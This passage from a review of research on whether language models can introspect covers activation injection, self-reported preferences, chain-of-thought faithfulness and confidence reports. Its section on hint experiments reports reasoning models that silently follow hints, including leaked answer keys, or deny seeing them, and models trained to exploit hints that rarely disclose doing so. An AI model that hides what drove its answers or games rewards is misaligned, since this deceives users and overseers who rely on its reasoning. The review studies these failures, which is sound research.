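### Signals that fade before the answer

The experiments so far relied on what models wrote. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead examined the probabilities that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, assigned to possible answers. They also changed the timing, injecting a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation and stopping before they asked about it. The text of that exchange was fixed in advance, so it contained no trace of the concept. To detect the injection, the model had to use the intermediate results it stores for earlier tokens.

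By default, the model almost always denied that anything had happened. The average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then expanded the prompt with a document that explained how a model could draw on its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

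An earlier abstract of *Latent Introspection* credits this to "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms". The revised abstract refers to a document arguing that introspection is possible. That description is safer, because the accuracy of the information doesn't seem to be what helped. With the document, the model did at least as well when the researchers falsely told it that they had retrained its weights. When they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", adding meaningless filler text helped most, bringing the model's accuracy to 84%.

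The document also had opposite effects on different models. The table gives accuracy on the direct question about an injected thought, averaged over trials with and without an injection, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 38% |

A score below 50% means Llama was less likely to say yes with an injection than without one. The choice of prompt can therefore make a model look better or worse at introspection, and there is no general method for choosing the right one.

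The researchers also used the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the final layer and reads off the most likely next token. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Information about the injection was present in the network, but most of it didn't reach the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to deny having such abilities, though they didn't test this.

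The model could sometimes identify which concept had been injected. When it had to pick from a list of nine, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". In the best condition, its answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of the 3.17 needed to identify all nine perfectly. Random noise injected at the same strength hardly changed the probability of "yes", so the model wasn't responding to just any disturbance.

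This is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks. Lederman and Mahowald object that reading a concept out of the network shows only that the injection still has an effect there, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. In the conditions where the concept was easiest to identify, the model detected injections no better than chance.

In their control tests, injections barely changed the model's answers to questions with obvious answers, as Lindsey had found with Claude. But on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections moved the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. The largest shift on the injection question was 39.1 points, though in several conditions the probability shifted more on these confusing questions than on the injection question. A model probably has no firm answer to a question about injected thoughts either,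 so easy factual questions may be too lenient a control.

### Which parts of the network produce the report

Two studies in 2026 traced how an injection leads to a report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey (2026), worked mainly with Gemma-3-27B and 500 concepts.

The researchers found a two-stage process. Soon after the layer where the concept is injected, certain features (recurring patterns of activity) respond to the disturbance, and a stronger disturbance produces a stronger response. The researchers call these features evidence carriers, and different concepts activate different ones. In later layers, a shared set of "gate" features promotes the answer "No" by default. The evidence carriers suppress these gates, which lets the model answer "Yes". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in still later layers, which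 supports the view that a model can detect an injection without identifying it.

The default "No" comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not distinguish between the two. In OLMo-3.1-32B, a later relative of the OLMo 2 models that Šekrst studied, the ability to distinguish them first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

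To find out what mattered in that stage, Macar and colleagues trained an earlier version of OLMo on 5,000 such pairs. Afterwards, it reported an injection 14.4 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. When they trained it on the preferred answers alone, it instead reported injections 13.5 points more often when there were none. The subject of the pairs made little difference, since the model kept the ability when any one area was left out of the data. This makes it unlikely that the model was repeating particular sentences about introspection it had been taught.

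Post-training also seems to suppress the ability. Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that leads Gemma to refuse requests. At a strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. A "no" from the altered model is more informative than one from the original. It would lower the probability of an injection from 50% to about 28%, because the altered model misses only 36.2% of injections.

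Training can raise the figures further. Adding a single trained vector to Gemma improved detection of concepts it hadn't seen in training by 75 percentage points, without increasing false alarms. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small open model to detect injections with 100% accuracy and name the injected concept with 84% accuracy. But training on detection improved naming only slightly, and neither kind of training carried over well to related tasks such as controlling a concept's activation. A high score after training may therefore reflect a skill specific to the test.

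Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concept vectors just point in a direction that makes the model answer yes. They found the direction that best separated easily detected concepts from hard ones, and swapped the vectors' components along it between the two groups. Detection of the easy concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping everything except that component lowered it almost as much, to 44.4%, so no single direction explains the result.

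### Asking where the injection was

A model's answer to a yes-or-no question may reflect a bias towards "yes". A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* proposed injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one, so that a general tendency to say yes wouldn't help. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, built a similar test with ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model had to give the word's label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't gather clues from its own writing.

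| Model | Named the right word | Answered "none" when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time, so these small models did well. Their scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers had kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. The format also affected the results. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none.

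Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads involved, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Swapping the output of 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the total, changed whether the model reported an injection. The researchers called these "gate" heads, which are different from the gate features that Macar and colleagues found. One or two "router" heads in a later layer mostly determined which word the model named. When the gate heads' output came from an injection at one word and the router heads' output came from an injection at another, the model named the word from the router heads' injection in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' injection in 3% to 5%.

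The test also bears on the rule that Singh and colleagues imagined, under which a model reports tampering whenever its activations are large enough. Models scored below chance at finding the right word when the injected patterns were random but as large as the concept vectors. Lindsey also found random vectors less effective on Opus 4.1, which reported only 9 in 100 even when they were much larger than a normal concept vector. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that models located well with concepts they located badly. The injected changes differed little in size and more in how strongly the gate heads responded to them, which a rule based on size alone can't explain.

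The objection about unusual prompts is harder to dismiss. Zou and colleagues put the concept word into the list without an injection, and the models rarely picked it out. This shows that an out-of-place word isn't enough, but it is a much milder disturbance than telling a model that it is obsessed with bread. Zou and colleagues also reject the objection's premise, because they count noticing an anomaly as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. Even under that definition, a developer who wanted a tampering alarm would need to know whether a strange prompt could set it off.

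### Replications on other models

Attempts to repeat Lindsey's experiment have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a search over layers and strengths that found no reply meeting all of Lindsey's criteria. At strengths where the model reliably named the concept, its text was nonsense. But according to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald found that the probability of "yes" rose in the same model's middle layers before later layers suppressed it. The model may therefore have carried a signal that its written replies did not show.

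*Introspection or entropy?* asks whether injection makes open models say yes only to questions about injected thoughts or also to unrelated questions. It concludes that current open models do not meet its conditions for separating introspection from reports that merely vary with an internal state. Zou and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hahami and colleagues (2025), who traced part of the success on yes-or-no questions to a general shift towards "yes". Results were more robust on harder versions of the task, in which the model chose among ten sentences.

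The broadest review is Shiller's *LLM Introspection*, published in December 2026 with the research organisation Eleos AI. Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. Shiller calls the current results "fairly messy" and finds that complicating factors can produce much of the appearance of introspection. The review also examines how accurate answers relate to the habit of denying mental states, which is built into the assistant's identity. A model with that habit could fail an introspection test for reasons unrelated to what it can detect, and weakening the habit could raise its score without giving it any new ability.

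Shiller concludes that these factors generally undermine the case for introspection, though not conclusively. The argument depends on the assumption that we shouldn't expect training to produce introspection. Someone who already thought introspection likely could read the same results as evidence of a real ability that prompts and post-training obscure, and the signals that fade in Qwen's last layers would support that reading. But the assumption is reasonable, since nobody trained these models to monitor their activations, and the gaslight trials show that at least some of them confuse an injection with a strange prompt.

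Shiller also notes that outsiders can't directly test the most plausible candidates for introspection, which are the leading companies' models. Since simpler explanations account for much of the apparent introspection in open models, Shiller places the burden on researchers with access to the leading models to show that those models are different. Anthropic could start by giving Claude the three-option test from Singh and colleagues.

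## Reports about reasons and preferences

Suppose a model reports that price matters most to it when it picks a printer, and tests of its choices confirm this. The report could be accurate for any of four reasons:

- Coincidence: the model named a feature at random and happened to be right.
- Common sense: most buyers care about price, so the model guessed that it does too.
- Stored self-knowledge: training taught the model that it prefers cheap printers, separately from whatever makes it prefer them.
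- Access to the process: the report draws on the same internal preference that produces the choices.

A report is causally grounded only if it depends on the process it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, use the example of the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has read about the heuristic can correctly guess that they are using it without noticing themselves do so. Morris and Plunkett argue that the difference matters for safety because training can't supply stored facts about every situation. A report that depends on the process is more likely to stay accurate in a new situation.

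### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled out coincidence and common sense by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. His two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Macbeth prefers the condo with the higher score

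$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the value of an attribute, rescaled so that different units are comparable, and $w_i$ is its weight. If the weight for ceiling height is negative, Macbeth likes low ceilings.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models, on 50 choices for each character. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used logistic regression to find the weights $\hat{w}_i$ that best explained them. The standard form of this method assumes that the probability of choosing option A over option B is

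$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \hat{w}_i (a_i - b_i)}},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two options' values for each attribute. If a model keeps picking the condo with the lower ceiling when little else separates the two, the regression gives ceiling height a large negative weight.

This lets the researchers check a model's reports independently, because they can work out its preferences without asking about them. In separate conversations, they told the models to consider a choice for each character and report only how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't infer the weights from those choices.

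The reported weights should be compared with the weights behind the model's choices rather than the weights the researchers drew, because a model may have learned the drawn weights imperfectly. The choices did follow the drawn weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations between the reported weights and the weights behind the choices were 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

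With 500 attributes, coincidence can't explain this, and the models couldn't have used common sense to guess random weights. But fine-tuning might have left some of a model's original preferences in place, so Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models the same questions. The original models' reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' weights.

Further training made the reports more accurate. After the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. For 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This last result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense can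 predict ordinary preferences. The training may partly have taught the models to express sensible guesses on a scale from −100 to 100.

The design doesn't rule out stored self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on choices may also have given the models a disposition to report the matching weights without introspection. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing, in which an intervention changes both a model's state and its report about that state, but the report doesn't depend on the state. They point out that the same doubt applies to an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. A model trained on thousands of purchases of cheap printers might likewise become more likely to write "I care about price" simply because thrifty choices tend to appear alongside such statements in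 human text.

### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues tried to settle the matter by repeating the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family and looking inside them. They kept each model's original weights fixed and added adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights. They trained the adapters only on choices and compared two checkpoints of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

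| Checkpoint | Correlation between choices and drawn weights | Correlation between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it was choosing. The earlier and later checkpoints make similar choices, but only the later one describes its preferences well.

Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately. In those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up negatively correlated with what the models' choices showed. Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain this. Before fine-tuning, all but the smallest model gave reports that matched their choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that the same common sense was guiding both.

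To find where in the network the preferences were stored, they then removed the adapters from more and more layers and noted when the choices and reports broke down. At the later checkpoint, the breakdown came five or six layers earlier in the network. To explain this, Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference stored in a late layer can still tip the choice between A and B but may come too late for the parts of the network that put information into words.

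Another experiment tested this idea more directly by controlling which layers could learn the preferences. The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, and it couldn't report accurately when adapters on all of them were trained. When the researchers trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers gave correlations around zero or below, so the improvement didn't come simply from having fewer weights to adjust. This is better evidence than the removal experiment, because the researchers chose the layers themselves instead of comparing two checkpoints that may differ in other ways.

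Gemma-4, a Google model family, showed some of the same results. Reports again agreed strongly with choices only in a large model, with 31 billion parameters, and the preferences again appeared in earlier layers when the reports were accurate. But the long delay between learning to choose and learning to report did not recur.

### A test that doesn't read the report

Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models to measure how far choices and reports rely on the same parts of the network. Both models in a pair learned one new character's preferences from the same data, one with a small new adapter on the early checkpoint and the other with a small new adapter on the late checkpoint. The researchers kept only pairs in which both models chose well but only the late-checkpoint model reported accurately.

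They used a method called attribution patching, which gradually turns the new adapter on and estimates how much each of its components contributes to the change in output. One run gives a list of scores for the choice, $s_{\text{choice}}$, and another gives a list for the report, $s_{\text{report}}$. The similarity between the two lists is

$$\frac{s_{\text{choice}} \cdot s_{\text{report}}}{\lVert s_{\text{choice}}\rVert \, \lVert s_{\text{report}}\rVert}.$$

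The similarity score equals 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions for reporting and choosing, and it is near 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate reporters, both tasks depended most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49.

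Because attribution scores only estimate causes, the researchers also switched on just the adapter components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many components as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

The similarity score doesn't take a report's meaning into account, so it would work even if the model wrote its weights in a code nobody could read. But researchers could learn what a high score means only by comparing reports with choices in cases where they could read and check both.

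Researchers also can't yet use the score to certify an individual model. Scores varied widely among the accurate reporters, with a standard deviation of 0.26, and some overlapped with the inaccurate reporters' scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is right but doesn't come from the process it describes. Such a report would be stored self-knowledge or something like it.

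The difference in scores could also reflect some other effect of longer training, because every accurate reporter was built on the late checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the early checkpoint. A comparison of 100 characters within the early checkpoint avoids this problem, but the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero.

The setting is also narrow, because the preferences are simple weighted sums of five attributes, stored in adapters added for the experiment and assigned to fictional characters. When a model reports how Gregor Samsa weighs noise against price in a washing machine, it describes how it chooses for him. A user who asks an assistant why it recommended a printer wants to know what caused that one decision, which may not have involved fixed weights.

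### Can another model predict it as well?

Researchers can also test a model's self-knowledge without examining its internals, by checking whether an outsider can describe the model as accurately as it describes itself. Psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson used this approach with people in 1977. They compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of outside observers, and the observers did about as well.

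*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used another model as the outsider. The researchers gave each model a prompt and asked it to predict something about its own answer, such as whether it would be an even number, what its second character would be, or whether it would favour the option that made more money. The models had to reply without reasoning in writing first. Before fine-tuning, they did little better than always guessing the most common answer, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on facts about its own behaviour, and a second model on the same facts about the first.

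| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

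A follow-up experiment makes it less likely that the model predicts its behaviour from stored facts about itself. Binder and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. This changed how it answered other prompts. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on a fixed store of facts about its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

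Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would answer and then reading off the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of a response, better than by guessing the most common value. Singh and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't distinguish this kind of simulation from inspection of internal states. The experiment also doesn't show that introspection arises without training, because the models had to be trained.

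Simulating a choice reveals the answer but not the reasons for it. A person can imagine being offered two printers and correctly predict which they would buy without knowing whether price or brand decided it. The advantage of self-prediction disappeared on a question closer to reasons. Llama predicted whether it would abandon an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Developers would like to know about this tendency, but asking Llama about it was no better than asking an informed outsider.

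Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise a further objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so either model might predict its own answers better than the other does simply because its general judgements match them. A fairer test would compare a model's predictions of its own answers with the predictions of a very similar model.

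They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. The first experiment used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, as with "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model assigns a probability to each sentence, and the difference

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

measures its internal preference without asking it anything. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable. If the model consults its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match a near-twin's.

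The more similar two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities, but there was no extra benefit when the two were the same model. Even when a model's answers were compared with its own probabilities, the correlation never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for a text, gave the same result, including for nonsense texts with no right answer. A separate analysis of the largest models did too.

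This is good evidence that untrained models don't answer questions about grammar by consulting their own probabilities. It is weaker evidence about self-reports, because "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English. A model that answers it from grammar books isn't wrong about itself. Linguists treat a native speaker's answer as evidence of the speaker's internal knowledge, and the result is mainly a reason not to treat a model's answer the same way. It doesn't overturn the findings of Binder and colleagues, whose models were trained for the task and asked about their own answers. But that study would be more convincing if it had compared Llama with a nearly identical model instead of GPT-4o.

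### Explanations that leave out the cause

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Readers may take this text as an account of why the model answered as it did. To test whether that account is accurate, researchers ask the model a question once without a hint and once with a hint that favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether it appears in the written reasoning.

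Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before models were trained to reason at length. They found that suggesting an answer in the prompt could sway a model even when its explanation didn't mention the suggestion. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in a similar way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models used hints in the question while writing that they saw none.

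Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which the models acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It averaged 69.7%, and a model's size did little to predict it. The kind of hint mattered a lot:

| What the hint told the model | Answers that switched | Share acknowledged in the reasoning |
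|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models were least open about social pressure and most open about hints that resembled cheating. Some switches may have been accidental, since any edit to a prompt can change an uncertain model's answer. The sixth kind of hint gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers switched. If 186 of the switches after each of the other hints were accidental, they would make up 29% of the cases in the first row and 6% of those in the last. Excluding them would raise the rates in those rows to about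 50% and 84%, so accidents could explain only part of the gap.

The figures also depend on the judging method. For the rates above, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, combining a keyword search with a panel of three other models, gave an average of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the 2025 figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, looser criteria and possible updates to the model. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies, and these results don't show that reasoning models became more open between 2025 and 2026.

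A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning and 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select one option, and a short reply may give no reasons at all. Either way, users who see only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

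*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it omits the hint. An explanation can be true but incomplete. Suppose an advertisement makes a model look more closely at one printer, and the model then finds that this printer is cheaper and picks it for that reason. "Because it was cheaper" would be accurate even though the model would have chosen differently without the advertisement. This defence is weaker when the hint points to a wrong answer, because the model has to find an argument for something false. Even then, the hint could have led the model to a bad argument that it actually relied on.

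Plunkett and colleagues also distinguish hint experiments, which test whether a model mentions an influence without being asked, from their own experiment, which tests whether it can report one when asked. A model that doesn't mention an influence unprompted might still be able to report it when asked.

Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that a model has access to its own reasoning, because any reader of the prompt could have pointed to the same hint. Hint experiments are therefore better at exposing incomplete explanations than at confirming causally grounded ones.

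Training can widen the gap between what drives a model's answer and the reasons it writes down. Young reports that Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach models to exploit hints for a higher score, and found that the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Rewarding only the final answer gives a model no incentive to explain how it reached that answer.

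### When the wording changes and the task doesn't

In the hint experiments, the explanation leaves out a cause that changed the answer. A report can also fail in the opposite way, by changing when what it is supposed to describe has stayed the same. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested for this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. With every action, they rated their state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One tool was described as resetting their "internal processing state to baseline", but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

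After a model used this tool, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had much less effect, so the ratings probably did not fall just because the model had taken a break from failing. The difference between the tools was clearest for Opus, whose rating fell by 1.48 points after the reset tool and not at all after the neutral one. For GPT-5.1, which reported little distress to begin with, the difference could be due to chance.

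Most of the effect came from the tool's description. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, the ratings fell by 1.29 points. Szeider also told the models to ignore soothing language and base their ratings only on progress with the task. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the tool, and Opus stopped using it.

These are reports about states, so the study doesn't show that a model's stated reasons are equally sensitive to wording. It does suggest a test, in which a researcher rewords the description of a printer without changing its features and checks whether the model chooses the same printer but explains the choice differently.

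Szeider gives two readings of the result. The models may have written what suited the story of a reset, with no relevant internal change. Or the description may have changed their internal state, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, and the lower ratings reported this correctly. On either reading, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going. But a lower rating isn't necessarily false, since a person can truthfully report feeling better about a hopeless task after a walk. Comparing the models' activations before and after the reset might help decide between these readings, but researchers would first need to know which activations, if any, a rating of 5 describes.

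## Reports of confidence

A researcher can test "I am 80% sure of this answer" as a forecast by checking whether about 80% of the answers given with that confidence are correct. To test it as a description of the model's internal state, the researcher has to change that state and see whether the stated figure changes with it.

A confidence report can be tested for accuracy and for whether it depends on the model's internal state, and it can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model writes "80%" after every answer in a quiz and happens to get 80% of the questions right. Its forecasts are accurate, but the figure doesn't depend on anything inside the model that varies between questions. Another model's figure might pass only the second test, because it varies with an internal signal that has little to do with whether its answers are right.

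### Scoring forecasts

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right, so that 80% of the answers it labels "80%" are right, and so on for every other figure. The usual summary is the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers. The Brier score instead compares each figure with its own outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

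where $p_i$ is the stated probability for answer $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. A third measure, AUROC, ignores the size of the figures and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

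Suppose four models answer the same ten questions, and each gets the same eight right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 100% for six right answers, 50% for the other four | 0 | 0.100 | 0.88 |
| 99% for the right answers, 90% for the wrong ones | 0.188 | 0.162 | 1.00 |
| 100% for every answer | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.50 |

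In the first row, each right answer adds $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and each wrong one adds $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$. The total is 1.6, and dividing by ten gives 0.16. The first two models are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's confidence reports help a user decide which answers to check. The third is badly calibrated, but a user who had learned that its "90%" means "wrong" could rely completely on its reports to identify wrong answers.

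Calibration is a property of a set of reports rather than a single one, and even ten answers are weak evidence of it. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence in each of ten answers. If each answer does have an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the model will still get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. If the real chance is only 60%, the model will get eight or more right about 17% of the time, and will then look calibrated or even underconfident.

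### Early work on model confidence

Much of the later research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability the models assigned to each lettered option. The largest models were well calibrated when the questions were in the right format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

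For open questions, a model first proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true or false. The probability it gave to "True" helped separate right answers from wrong ones, especially if the model had first seen several of its own alternative answers. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. These predictions carried over partly to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

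Kadavath and colleagues distinguish judging whether an answer is true from predicting whether a particular model can answer a question. Only the second task is about the model, because an answer's truth depends on the world even if the model wrote the answer. But a model could do well on the second task by judging how hard the question is for anyone. To check for this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which is modest evidence of self-knowledge.

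This study used the probabilities that models compute. Most users can't see those, so they have to rely on verbal confidence, the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is.

### Where the stated figure comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, or assesses its answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieves the result later. The experiments were mainly on Gemma-3-27B with trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer and a line break, followed by more text that ended where the model had to state its confidence. Activations at the line break can't depend on later text, so they couldn't reflect the coming request for a rating.

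Even so, adding a pattern typical of high-confidence answers to the activations at the line break raised the rating, and adding the opposite pattern lowered it. The same changes one token later had no effect. When the researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence question didn't lower it in this way, so the activations at the line break seem to carry an assessment of the answer as well as its content.

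By contrast, none of the three kinds of interference that the researchers tried at the last position before the answer affected stated confidence. The activations there determine the first token of the answer, so interfering with them should have changed the rating if stated confidence were a readout of how strongly the model favoured that token. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the activations at the line break.

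The stated figure therefore depends, at least partly, on an internal assessment that the model makes before anyone asks for one. That assessment isn't a memory of having produced the answer, because the activations at the line break depend only on the preceding text and would be the same if a person had typed the answer there.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

Confidence matters more if it also guides what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o four-option multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence from the output probabilities. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose on 56.6% of them. It abstained more often when its earlier confidence was lower, and was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%.

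To test for a causal link, the researchers pushed Gemma-3-27B's activations towards high or low confidence. Without a push, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. This rose to 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

A pattern in the activations controls abstention, but it may not represent confidence alone. The researchers found it by comparing two sets of questions, one where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining and one where that preference was weak, so the pattern may also include an inclination to abstain. The same problem affects their estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence, because their measure of that shift includes the probability of the "abstain" option.

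In another test, GPT-4o was told to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold. Its decisions depended on both its confidence and the threshold, but it abstained far more often than the instruction required. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it still abstained about half the time.

The researchers also collected verbal confidence in a separate step. In all four models they tested, it helped predict abstention even after controlling for the output probabilities. But it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

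### Commitment more than correctness

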